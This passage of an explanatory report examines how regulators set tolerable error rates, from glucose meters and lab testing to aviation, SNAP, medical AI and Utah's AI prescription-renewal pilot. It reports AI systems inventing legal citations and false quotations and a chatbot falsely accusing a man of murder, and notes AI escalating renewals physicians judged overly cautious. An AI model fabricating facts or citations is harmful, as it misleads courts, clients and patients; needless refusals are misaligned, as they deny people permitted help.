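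A glucose meter should show an error code when the level is outside its measuring range, which is a form of abstention. The manufacturer can narrow that range if the meter is unreliable at very low levels. But the FDA normally expects the range to cover at least 50 to 400 mg/dL, so a manufacturer can't pass by having the meter show an error code for all the difficult cases.

The limits apply to the readings in the study, not to an upper confidence bound on the meter's true error rate. With 350 readings, a meter can have 3 that are off by more than 20% and still meet the 99% limit, although the upper bound on its true error rate would be about 2.2%. A meter with a true error rate of 1% would meet that limit only slightly more than half the time. The limits are recommendations, and the FDA may clear a meter that misses them if other features make up for it.

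The tolerable error for the same measurement depends on its use. Laboratories have to measure glucose more accurately than home meters do. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a laboratory's result to be within 8% or 6 mg/dL of the target, whichever is greater. One likely reason for the stricter limit is that doctors use laboratory results to diagnose diabetes, whereas home meters are for managing it.

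An approved programme sends each laboratory at least five samples for each test, three times a year. The eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* sets the pass mark at 80% for most tests and 100% for blood groups, where a mistake could kill a transfusion patient. A laboratory that misses the deadline for returning results scores zero.

The 80% pass mark allows one mistake in five samples. It doesn't mean that regulators accept errors in a fifth of patients' results. A laboratory that got 20% of samples wrong would still pass about 74% of the time, so a single test is a weak check. The regulations therefore target repeated failure, meaning two failures in a row or two out of three. A laboratory with a 20% error rate would have about a 17% chance of failing at least two of a year's three tests, compared with less than 0.2% for one with a 5% error rate.

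The first time a laboratory fails repeatedly, the government may require only training or technical help, unless patients are in immediate danger or the laboratory has a poor record. Tougher sanctions include suspending its certificate for at least six months. To get the certificate back, the laboratory has to pass two tests in a row.

Regulators can tighten these limits. The latest revision took legal effect in July 2024, according to the CDC's *CLIA Proficiency Testing Final Rule*. Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing* shows that the permitted difference fell from 10% to 8% for albumin, a blood protein, and from 30% to 20% for alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme.

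#### Tests that need judgement

Reading cervical smear tests is closer to writing free text, because someone has to look at a slide and decide what it shows. Each person who reads slides takes a ten-slide test every year and needs 90% to pass. At least three pathologists must have agreed unanimously on the right answer for each slide, and a biopsy must have confirmed any cancer or precancerous change.

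The scoring depends on how serious a mistake is. For the supervisors who interpret slides, it works like this:

| What the slide shows | What the reader reports | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Any category | The correct category | 10 |
| Normal | A low-grade or high-grade abnormality | 0 |
| Normal | Unsatisfactory for diagnosis | 5 |
| High-grade abnormality or cancer | Unsatisfactory for diagnosis | 0 |
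| High-grade abnormality or cancer | Normal | −5 |

A supervisor who gets nine of ten slides right passes with 90% if the one mistake is a false alarm, but fails with 85% if it is calling a cancer normal. Declining to judge a cancer slide earns no points but avoids the five-point penalty, so a supervisor who is unsure does better to decline than to call it normal.

People who fail take another test within 45 days. After a second failure, they need retraining, and someone else must recheck their slides until they pass. After a third, they must stop reading slides until they complete at least 35 hours of further education and pass another test. These rules are very similar to the hospital's rollback trigger, which returns the AI to supervised use.

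### One failure in a billion flight hours

US law requires catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, gives approximate numbers for how rare these and less serious failures should be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
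| Major | Distress to passengers, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

There is no limit for failures that don't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment system.

The figure of one in a billion comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all such failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft have been acceptably safe in service, though it attributes much of that to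 safe design.

Manufacturers check this limit by calculating the probability of a catastrophe from the failure rates of the parts. If a catastrophe requires three parts to fail in the same hour, and each independently fails once in 1,000 hours, its probability is one in a billion per hour. Manufacturers can't check the limit by counting failures, because by the rule of three a test would need three billion flight hours without a failure, and one aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly one billion.

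That calculation is wrong if the same fault can disable all three parts, so manufacturers also have to look for common causes of failure. The FAA doesn't accept the number alone as sufficient evidence. In general, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, and a good calculation doesn't help if experience shows that the failure can happen.

When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, a process in which engineers write down everything the system must do, check that the list is complete, and verify that the design meets it. The more harm a malfunction could do, the more rigorous the process must be.

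### Payment errors and the 6% line

The US food assistance programme, SNAP, shows what can go wrong when a limit has large consequences but the measurement is imprecise. Until now, the federal government has paid for all the benefits. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, explain that a 2025 law changes this from October 2027. A state with an error rate below 6% will still pay nothing. The others will pay 5% of benefits if their rate is at least 6%, 10% if it is at least 8%, and 15% if it is at least 10%. (For the first two years, some states with rates of 13.33% or more will be exempt.)

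The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reports a national error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025, with only nine states below 6%. The department already used 6% as a threshold before the change, and states at or above it must submit a plan to correct the causes of their errors (USDA, 2025).

Reviewers calculate the rate from dollars rather than cases. They add overpayments to underpayments and divide the total by all benefits paid, so $200 too much for one family and $200 too little for another count as $400 of error. They ignore differences of up to $58 in fiscal 2026, according to the USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). The rate also excludes cases where a state wrongly turns away an eligible family. A state could therefore lower its rate by rejecting people with complicated circumstances, much as an AI system can lower its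 error rate by declining hard questions.

State officials review a random sample of cases, and federal officials recheck about a third of them. In 2023 the federal samples ranged from 155 cases in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin. The 95% confidence interval for a state's error rate is typically about 4.4 percentage points wide, but the middle payment tiers are only 2 points wide. Using the 2023 figures, Bauer and Schanzenbach calculate that Montana would have had a 48% chance of paying nothing and a 52% chance of paying 5% of benefits, depending on which cases were sampled. California could have owed nothing or more than $2 billion.

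An older system of penalties, still in force, allows for this uncertainty by penalising a state only if the lower bound of its confidence interval is above 105% of the national rate for two years in a row. The hospital's rule for AI instead requires the *upper* bound to be below the limit. For a state with a typical margin of error, the measured rate would have to be about 3.8% or lower to be confidently below 6%, and about 8.2% or higher to be confidently above it. When a result is uncertain, the lower bound favours the organisation under test, while the upper bound protects the people its errors would hurt. The upper bound makes more sense for approving a new medical system, since the hospital can carry on without the system.

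### A careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a non-numerical safety standard for self-driving cars. It requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall than they would be without the cars. The government authorises each type of vehicle, must monitor how authorised vehicles perform, and can fine the company responsible or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

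This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such driving made up 10% of the miles and caused 50% of the crashes, careful drivers would have a crash rate of about 56% of the average, and a car that was 10% safer than average would fall well short of the standard. The real figure depends on what counts as careful, which the standard doesn't define, so someone still has to set a measurable limit before a test can show whether a car meets it.

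A similar standard could be useful where people currently do a job badly. A chatbot could easily beat the Canadian tax helpline on general questions about individual taxes, but a "careful and competent" agent would presumably look up the rule and get most of the questions right. The agency could estimate such an agent's error rate by giving trained staff enough time and marking their answers the same way as the chatbot's.

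### The first autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The system examines photographs of the retina and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it prompts the user to retake them.

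In a 2018 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported the trial behind the decision. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a short training course. A specialist reading centre used more detailed images to determine who had more than mild disease.

The researchers decided in advance that the system had to detect more than 85% of the people with the disease (its sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (its specificity). After adjusting for how they had recruited patients, they reported a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The system could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

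| | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| System referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| System did not refer the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The system was wrong about 90 of these 819 people, or 11%, missing 25 cases and raising 65 false alarms. A false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment, while a missed case may go untreated until the next screening. Separate targets let the FDA judge these two risks individually, which a single limit on all errors would not have allowed.

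The measured sensitivity was above the target, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial didn't show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was above the target too. Under a stricter rule like the hospital's, the system would have needed a better result or a larger trial. That requirement might have kept a useful system out of use, since many people with diabetes don't get their eyes checked at all.

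### The EU's accuracy duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their life, but doesn't say what level is appropriate. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking the rules for high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

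Publishing the accuracy figure helps buyers only if the provider chooses a sensible measure, and a provider could pick whichever one makes its system look best. A buyer should ask for the error rate per answer, the number of severe errors and the share of questions the system declined.

Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so most everyday uses of chatbots fall outside it. High-risk systems include many medical devices, AI that sorts job applicants, and AI that helps courts research and interpret the law. A law firm's own research tool usually isn't high-risk, and neither is a shop's customer service chatbot or a gardening assistant. Other laws may still apply to these tools. For example, EU privacy law requires personal data to be accurate, and Li and colleagues describe a case in which ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had murdered his children.

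The accuracy duty was due to apply from August 2026. A revision known as the digital omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Companies that follow an official EU standard can presume they comply with the duties it covers. The standards seem more likely to explain how to choose and measure accuracy than to set one limit, because the duty covers systems as different as exam marking and border control.

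Li and colleagues criticise EU law for relying too heavily on accuracy. They worry that users question a system less as it becomes more accurate, which is part of what they call the "accuracy paradox". They also point out that a system can mislead or manipulate people without saying anything false, and that millions of people who get the same accurate answers may encounter fewer points of view. They find US law more flexible but fragmented, with no coherent protection against these harms. Their remedies include having systems express uncertainty, testing for a range of perspectives, and giving users more power to challenge what they read.

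Parts of this critique are persuasive. A limit on false statements wouldn't catch Reiter's misleading basketball report, and reviewers may well catch a smaller share of errors as systems improve. But Li and colleagues probably overstate how much the AI Act depends on accuracy, since Article 14 separately requires human oversight and mentions automation bias. The concern about points of view matters more for a chatbot discussing politics than for one answering questions about doses, where everyone should get the same answer. Li and colleagues don't oppose greater accuracy, and their argument is better read as a case for adding requirements than for dropping error limits.

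### What the FDA reviews, and what it doesn't

The FDA has no general error limit for AI either. When a company applies to sell an AI medical device, the agency looks at whether the evidence supports the device's intended use, often by comparing the device with one already on the market. The company can also submit a plan for future updates, including how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. This is similar to the hospital's rule that each new version must pass a test before anyone relies on it.

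Much medical AI never reaches this review. A 2016 law excludes software for administrative tasks, for general wellness and for some uses of patient records. It also excludes some *clinical decision support*, meaning software that helps health professionals make decisions. To be excluded, this software can't analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and also relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

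The hospital's system for answering nurses' questions might therefore avoid review if it showed which passages of the drug reference it had used and nurses had time to read them. They might not have time when a decision is urgent. A system that sent the same answers directly to patients wouldn't qualify, because the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

The exclusion assumes that professionals who can check a recommendation will check it well. This is doubtful, because measured catch rates for human checkers are low. Being able to check the basis for a recommendation is useful, but it doesn't show how many errors get through. A hospital that buys software no regulator has reviewed has to measure that itself.

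Some regulators have instead approved individual services, such as Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals and an AI law firm in England.

### What carries over to free text

The glucose limits work because there is one true value and a simple way to measure how far a reading is from it. Most sentences can't be measured this way. No percentage describes the difference between "take it with food" and "take it on an empty stomach". A tolerance can still apply to numbers within a text, such as a dose or a refund, if the hospital or company decides in advance how large a difference matters, as SNAP does for payments with its $58 threshold.

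For everything else, the smear test is a better model. The hospital's pharmacists already list what each answer must contain, and the hospital could require three of them to agree on every list.

Requiring unanimous agreement can make the error rate look too low, because it excludes the questions that experts disagree about, which are often the hardest. Suppose the pharmacists can't agree on 150 of 1,000 questions. If the AI gets 2% of the other 850 wrong, the hospital will report an error rate of 2%. But if a better-informed panel would have found errors in 10% of the disputed answers, the true rate is 3.2%. The hospital should report how many questions it left out, and might require the AI to pass such questions to a pharmacist.

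Point penalties also become less useful in longer tests, because each error lowers the score less. On the ten-slide smear test, one missed cancer is enough to fail a supervisor. The 20-slide version gives 5 points for a correct answer and deducts 10 for a missed cancer, so one miss still lowers the score to 85%. On a 100-question test with the same ratio, someone whose only error was equally severe would score 97% and pass easily. A long test therefore needs a separate limit on severe errors, as in aviation.

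Aviation's method of proving that failures are extremely rare is much harder to copy. Engineers can combine the failure rates of separate parts, but nobody knows how to divide a language model into parts with known, independent error rates. Development assurance is also difficult to apply, because a model learns from examples and its developers can't trace each answer to a written requirement. The principle that no single failure should cause a catastrophe does apply to AI. The hospital's overdose blocker follows it, as long as one fault can't make both the model and the blocker fail. If both rely on a drug database with a wrong maximum dose, the blocker won't catch the model's mistake.

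Two practices from blood testing could be applied to AI with hardly any change. The first is testing with ordinary users, so the nurses should type the questions without help from the vendor. The second is repeated testing after approval. A laboratory has to treat test samples like patients' specimens, and the hospital could likewise mix questions that have agreed answers into the system's normal work. Unlike a laboratory, an AI system can answer hundreds of these questions a month, which would give a far more precise error rate than the five samples a laboratory tests three times a year.

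## What error rate is tolerable in medicine?

The tolerable error rate in medicine depends on who could catch a mistake before it reaches the patient and on what the patient would do without the AI. The table applies the break-even formula to four tasks. The calculation again uses an invented cost of 100,000 for each harmful error that gets through, and it ignores the time spent on checking.

| Task | Who might catch an error | Value of a correct output | Catch rate | Break-even rate for harmful errors |
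|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a note | The doctor who was in the room | 50 | 80% | 0.25% |
| Summarising a long record | A doctor who hasn't read it | 50 | 30% | 0.07% |
| Advising someone who can't see a doctor | Nobody | 1,000 | 0% | 1% |
| Deciding on treatment alone | Nobody | 50 | 0% | 0.05% |

The values and catch rates are invented too. Advice has the loosest limit here only because the person has no better option, and a chatbot often can't tell whether the person asking has one.

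### Notes and record summaries

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Asgari and colleagues had doctors label 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that AI had written from consultation transcripts. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells software that writes such notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, counting both fabrications and sentences that reversed what the patient said. The notes wrongly left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

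These rates look low partly because they are per sentence. The doctors rated 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. That is about 0.8 major errors per note, and more than three quarters of them are omissions. If the doctor who signs the note catches 80%, about one major error gets through in every six notes. If each draft is worth 50, the system breaks even when an uncaught major error costs about 300 on average. If more than about 1 in 330 of these uncaught errors did the harm priced at 100,000, the hospital would be better off without the drafts.

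This calculation is probably too harsh. The figures combine 18 versions of the system, and the best versions made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. Doctors would make some of the same omissions themselves, so only the extra errors should count against the AI. Still, commercial products continue to make errors. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) describes a comparison of two AI scribes with ordinary note-writing. Both improved some measures of burnout among doctors but still produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

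Summaries of a whole hospital stay are harder to check, because the doctor who receives one often never met the patient in hospital. In *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) had physicians compare AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing which were which. The AI's summaries contained 2.91 errors on average and the physicians' 1.82. The typical AI error was no more dangerous than the typical human one, so the AI would be as safe as the physicians if it made about 37% fewer errors. That target is much easier to reach than an error rate near zero, and newer models may already have reached it.

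### Advice to patients

The accuracy of a chatbot's answers can be a poor guide to what patients end up doing. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a possible cause and decide what to do, such as treating the problem at home or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

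When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the AI models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than people without a chatbot. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't pick the right suggestion from those they received.

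A company that tested only the model would have reported an error rate of about 5% for naming conditions, even though its users were wrong about 65% of the time. If a chatbot leaves people no better off on average than their usual sources, as in this experiment, no error rate is low enough. The models were from 2024. Newer ones may produce better follow-up questions, but it would take another test with real users to show that.

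### When a more accurate system is more dangerous

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, looked at how dangerous a model's wrong answers are. They call their method SaFE-Scale. They gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology, and a radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options were *high-risk*, meaning that acting on them could plausibly harm the patient, delay care or lead to serious mismanagement. Each model answered every question under six conditions, five of which are in the table. (In the sixth, the researchers filled the model's input with as much retrieved text as it could hold, which made answers slower and hardly more accurate.)

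| What the model had besides the question | Correct answers | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Text from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A report from several rounds of search and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| A clinician's explanation | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| The same, with one distracting sentence added | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |

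Of the two search methods, the more elaborate one gave more correct answers but also more high-risk errors, so a hospital that chose by accuracy would have picked the more dangerous method. The distracting sentence lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points but raised high-risk errors by about a third.

Otherwise, accuracy and safety mostly moved together. The share of wrong answers that were high-risk stayed between 40% and 47%, so the surest way to reduce dangerous answers was to reduce wrong ones. The clinician's explanation reduced them the most, but the clinician knew the correct answer, so the result shows what ideal evidence could achieve rather than what a hospital could buy. The averages also include some very small models, so they are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

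Having the models decline to answer when they were unsure would have prevented only some of the high-risk errors. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly and checking how consistently the model chose the same option. Given only the question, models gave high-risk wrong answers 12.0% of the time, including 8.0% of the time with at least 80% confidence. Withholding every answer below 80% confidence would therefore have let through two thirds of the high-risk errors, and more than three quarters when the models used the more elaborate search.

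The dangerous errors were also concentrated in a few questions. On the 15 worst, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk option when they had no other information. Those questions were 7.5% of the test but accounted for between a third and three fifths of the high-risk errors. If a hospital could recognise such questions in advance, sending them to a doctor would help more than a small improvement in average accuracy. A second model wouldn't be much of a safeguard, since on some of these questions nearly all the models chose a high-risk option.

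### Utah's prescription renewals

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing AI on a narrow treatment decision, whether a patient should continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. Normally only licensed professionals may authorise this, but the state can waive such rules for AI companies during a trial. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that prescription renewals began in December 2025.

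The patient proves their identity and photographs an old label or pill bottle. The software reads the photograph and checks an electronic prescription network for a newer prescription. The AI then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the drug requires. If it finds no problem, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug. It passes complicated or worrying cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

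The contract lists 192 drugs and excludes controlled substances. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Most of the drugs are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but their risks vary widely. Wrongly renewing vitamin E will rarely matter. The list also contains blood thinners and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can be dangerous for someone who has developed heart disease since the original prescription. The state has since removed one drug, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board.

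The contract gives the AI more autonomy in three phases:

| Phase | Which patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that in the first phase physicians review the first 250 requests for each group of medicines, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says they review the first 250 patients. The contract supports the second version, because it counts the first 250 patients "processed through the system" and doesn't mention drug groups. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the practice may have changed since. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in the second phase, but the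 contract requires them to check every case.

The difference between the two counts matters a great deal for the riskier drugs. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, so counting by class would require 2,250 reviews before the first phase ended, while counting overall requires 250. If patients requested each drug equally often, only six or seven of those 250 requests would be for blood thinners and related drugs. Six correct decisions in a row would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 39%. Across all the drugs, 250 cases without an error would show only that the rate was below about 1.2%.

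The contract also sets no minimum for how often physicians agree with the AI, how often the AI approves requests or how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, though the company must report all three rates. The state can end the trial at any time and for any reason, which is a useful safeguard. But without minimums fixed in advance, there is no real deployment gate between the phases.

### Three agreement rates

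Doctronic and the state have published three figures for how often physicians agree with the AI, but they aren't successive measurements of the same thing.

| Agreement | Who agreed with the AI | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | A clinician, about the treatment plan | 500 urgent-care visits before the pilot |
| 91% | The first physician to review the case | Renewals the AI recommended in the pilot's first five months |
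| 97% | At least one of two physicians | The same renewals |

The 99.2% comes from a study that Doctronic's founders co-wrote and cited in their proposal to the state. In that study, the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. The state cited the study as showing agreement in more than 99% of cases, and critics objected that it wasn't peer-reviewed, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). A bigger weakness is that the study covered urgent care by video or phone, where the problem is usually new, rather than the renewal of long-term drugs.

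The fall from 99.2% to 91% and the later rise to 97% therefore don't show that the AI got worse and then improved. When the first physician wanted more information before renewing, a second physician reviewed the case and usually agreed with the AI. Doctronic later publicly reported 97% agreement, which counts a renewal as correct if either physician accepted it.

Rechecking only the disagreements makes the AI look better, as it does when a test's answer key is rechecked only where the AI's answers differ from it. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every renewal and objected to 9% of them, as the first did, and that both objected to the same 3%. Then at least one physician would have objected to 15% of the renewals. The AI's score would be 85% if both physicians had to accept a renewal, 91% if only one physician reviewed it, and 97% if acceptance by either was enough.

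The state's first data also cover the requests that the AI did not approve. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overly cautious. Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 2 that both physicians questioned, and it escalated about 9 that physicians thought it could have approved.

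That is a sensible balance for a new system, and the state welcomed the caution. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would probably also let through more that physicians object to, so the company would need to repeat the first phase with the new version.

In October 2026, the public radio station KUER published newer data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The earlier 72% approval rate probably leaves out requests that never reached a decision, for instance because the patient gave up or the photograph was unreadable. If the AI renews only a quarter of requests, the service saves doctors and patients less time than the approval rate suggests.

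Physicians flagged safety concerns in 13 of the reviewed renewals, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI on each. If they reviewed about 600, that is roughly 2%, in line with the earlier data and more than 40 times the invented limit of 0.05%. But the limit is for harmful errors, and many of these may have been minor. About three months into the pilot, the state reported that the disagreements so far carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). Even if none of the 600 renewals had a severe error, the true rate of severe errors could be as high as 0.5%, ten times the limit.

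### The dispute

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it started. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

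The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks about the things the board had listed, and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to review the data with them.

The last of these points is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't justify moving to the second, when patients will get their drugs before any physician has looked at the request. That reason also holds only if the reviewing physicians catch the AI's mistakes despite automation bias. The state has promised to require the company to show "consistent safety" before the second phase, but again it gives no figure.

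The American College of Physicians (2026) said in June that it opposes autonomous renewals until independent, peer-reviewed evidence shows they are safe. It wants tests of whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses drugs, or works less well for some groups of patients. It also argued that agreement rates alone can't establish safety. At the time, the only reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

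The state has since responded to some of this criticism by setting up a working group with the board, tightening the requirements on health records and having the company clarify its terms on liability. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's figures. In October, the state brought in outside evaluators as it announced more health pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

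### Why agreement isn't safety

An AI and a physician can agree because both lack the same information. The reviewers judged each renewal using what the AI had gathered, largely from the patient. But levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, are safe only with regular blood tests. Nonalgorithmic cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to laboratory results. They point out that its rules cannot escalate a case based on data it does not have.

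Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescription renewals are unsafe because of a test result that neither the AI nor the reviewer can see. The AI approves all 1,000, and the reviewer objects to 10 of the safe ones. The AI and the reviewer agree on 99% of the renewals, but all 20 unsafe ones reach patients.

A high agreement rate may also be easy to achieve, because most renewals are routine. If physicians would have approved the requests they called overly cautious escalations, a program that approved everything would have matched the first physician in about 74% of the Utah cases. Doctronic's AI matched in about 85%, counting both approvals and escalations. It therefore did some useful sorting, but much less than 91% or 97% might suggest. The state has told the board that physicians agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but physicians make mistakes too, and a shared mistake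 still counts as agreement.

Some disagreements with physicians aren't errors by the AI. A physician who asks for another blood test may be too careful, and a patient who runs out of a blood pressure drug while waiting for the result could come to harm. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. The board described how a careful renewal should work, but the renewals most patients get may be less careful.

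Counting harm directly would avoid these problems, but the pilot is too small for that, and the contract requires Doctronic to report only the complaints and bad outcomes it becomes aware of. The lack of serious reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. A patient whose kidneys slowly deteriorate on the wrong drug may never connect the damage with a renewal months earlier.

A better test would use trained actors or simulated patients whose records contain a reason not to renew, such as a recent abnormal blood test. If the AI approved none of 299 such requests, the state could infer that it approves fewer than 1% of unsafe requests. If 2% of real requests are unsafe, fewer than 0.02% of all requests would lead to an unsafe renewal, which is within the invented limit. The planted problems would have to resemble real ones, and some should be visible only in the patient's medical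 record. If the AI can't access the record, it will probably miss many of those problems, and the state needs to know that before physicians stop checking renewals in advance.

The state could send the same requests to ordinary clinics. If the clinics approved 10% of the unsafe requests and the AI approved 3%, the AI would fail the 1% test but still be safer than what patients have now. Officials should therefore decide in advance whether to judge the AI against a fixed limit or against the clinics' rate.

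## What error rate is tolerable in legal work?

Courts tolerate weak arguments but no invented cases. The other side can answer a weak argument, and the judge can reject it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets lawyers argue for changing the law, as long as the argument isn't frivolous. An invented case is a false statement about what a court has decided. Nobody can weigh it against other cases, and somebody has to waste time searching for it.

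### The duty to check

Lawyers have to check what they cite, however they found it. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court considered a brief prepared with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. The cases in the brief were real, but some of the quotations were false. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the judgment, *United States v. Farris*, on the "duties of competence and candor that apply no matter the tools attorneys use". The court held that citing real cases didn't excuse the lawyer, who had left the checking to staff.

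Nebraska's Supreme Court applied the same duty in *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, to a lawyer whose brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that don't exist. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that she admitted checking too little and couldn't explain where the cases came from, but denied using generative AI to write that section. The court didn't establish their source either, but it removed the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

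The duty therefore doesn't depend on how accurate a tool is. Suppose one tool invents 1 citation in 20 and another invents 1 in 10,000. A lawyer can safely use the first if they look up and read every case, but would breach the duty by using even the second without checking anything. A court will probably notice the breach only if a citation turns out to be false.

The federal court in Nebraska requires every brief to certify either that no generative AI was used to prepare it or that a person who signed it verified all the generated text, including the citations, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rules on AI. Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that California's state bar and the Supreme Court of Texas have proposed similar rules.

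By the break-even formula, a lawyer should sometimes stop checking. If a legal error has a hypothetical cost of 20,000 and looking up a case costs 5, the lookup is no longer worthwhile once a tool invents fewer than 1 citation in 4,000. The duty to check still applies, with good reason, because much of the burden of not checking falls on other people. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that if a lawyer doesn't check, opponents, clerks and judges have to.

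Clients can suffer as well. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case from March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out a brief with numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations and dismissed the client's appeal. The lawyer had told the court he hadn't used AI. He later admitted he had, and the court suspended him indefinitely, according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*.

### Strict for filings, looser for drafts

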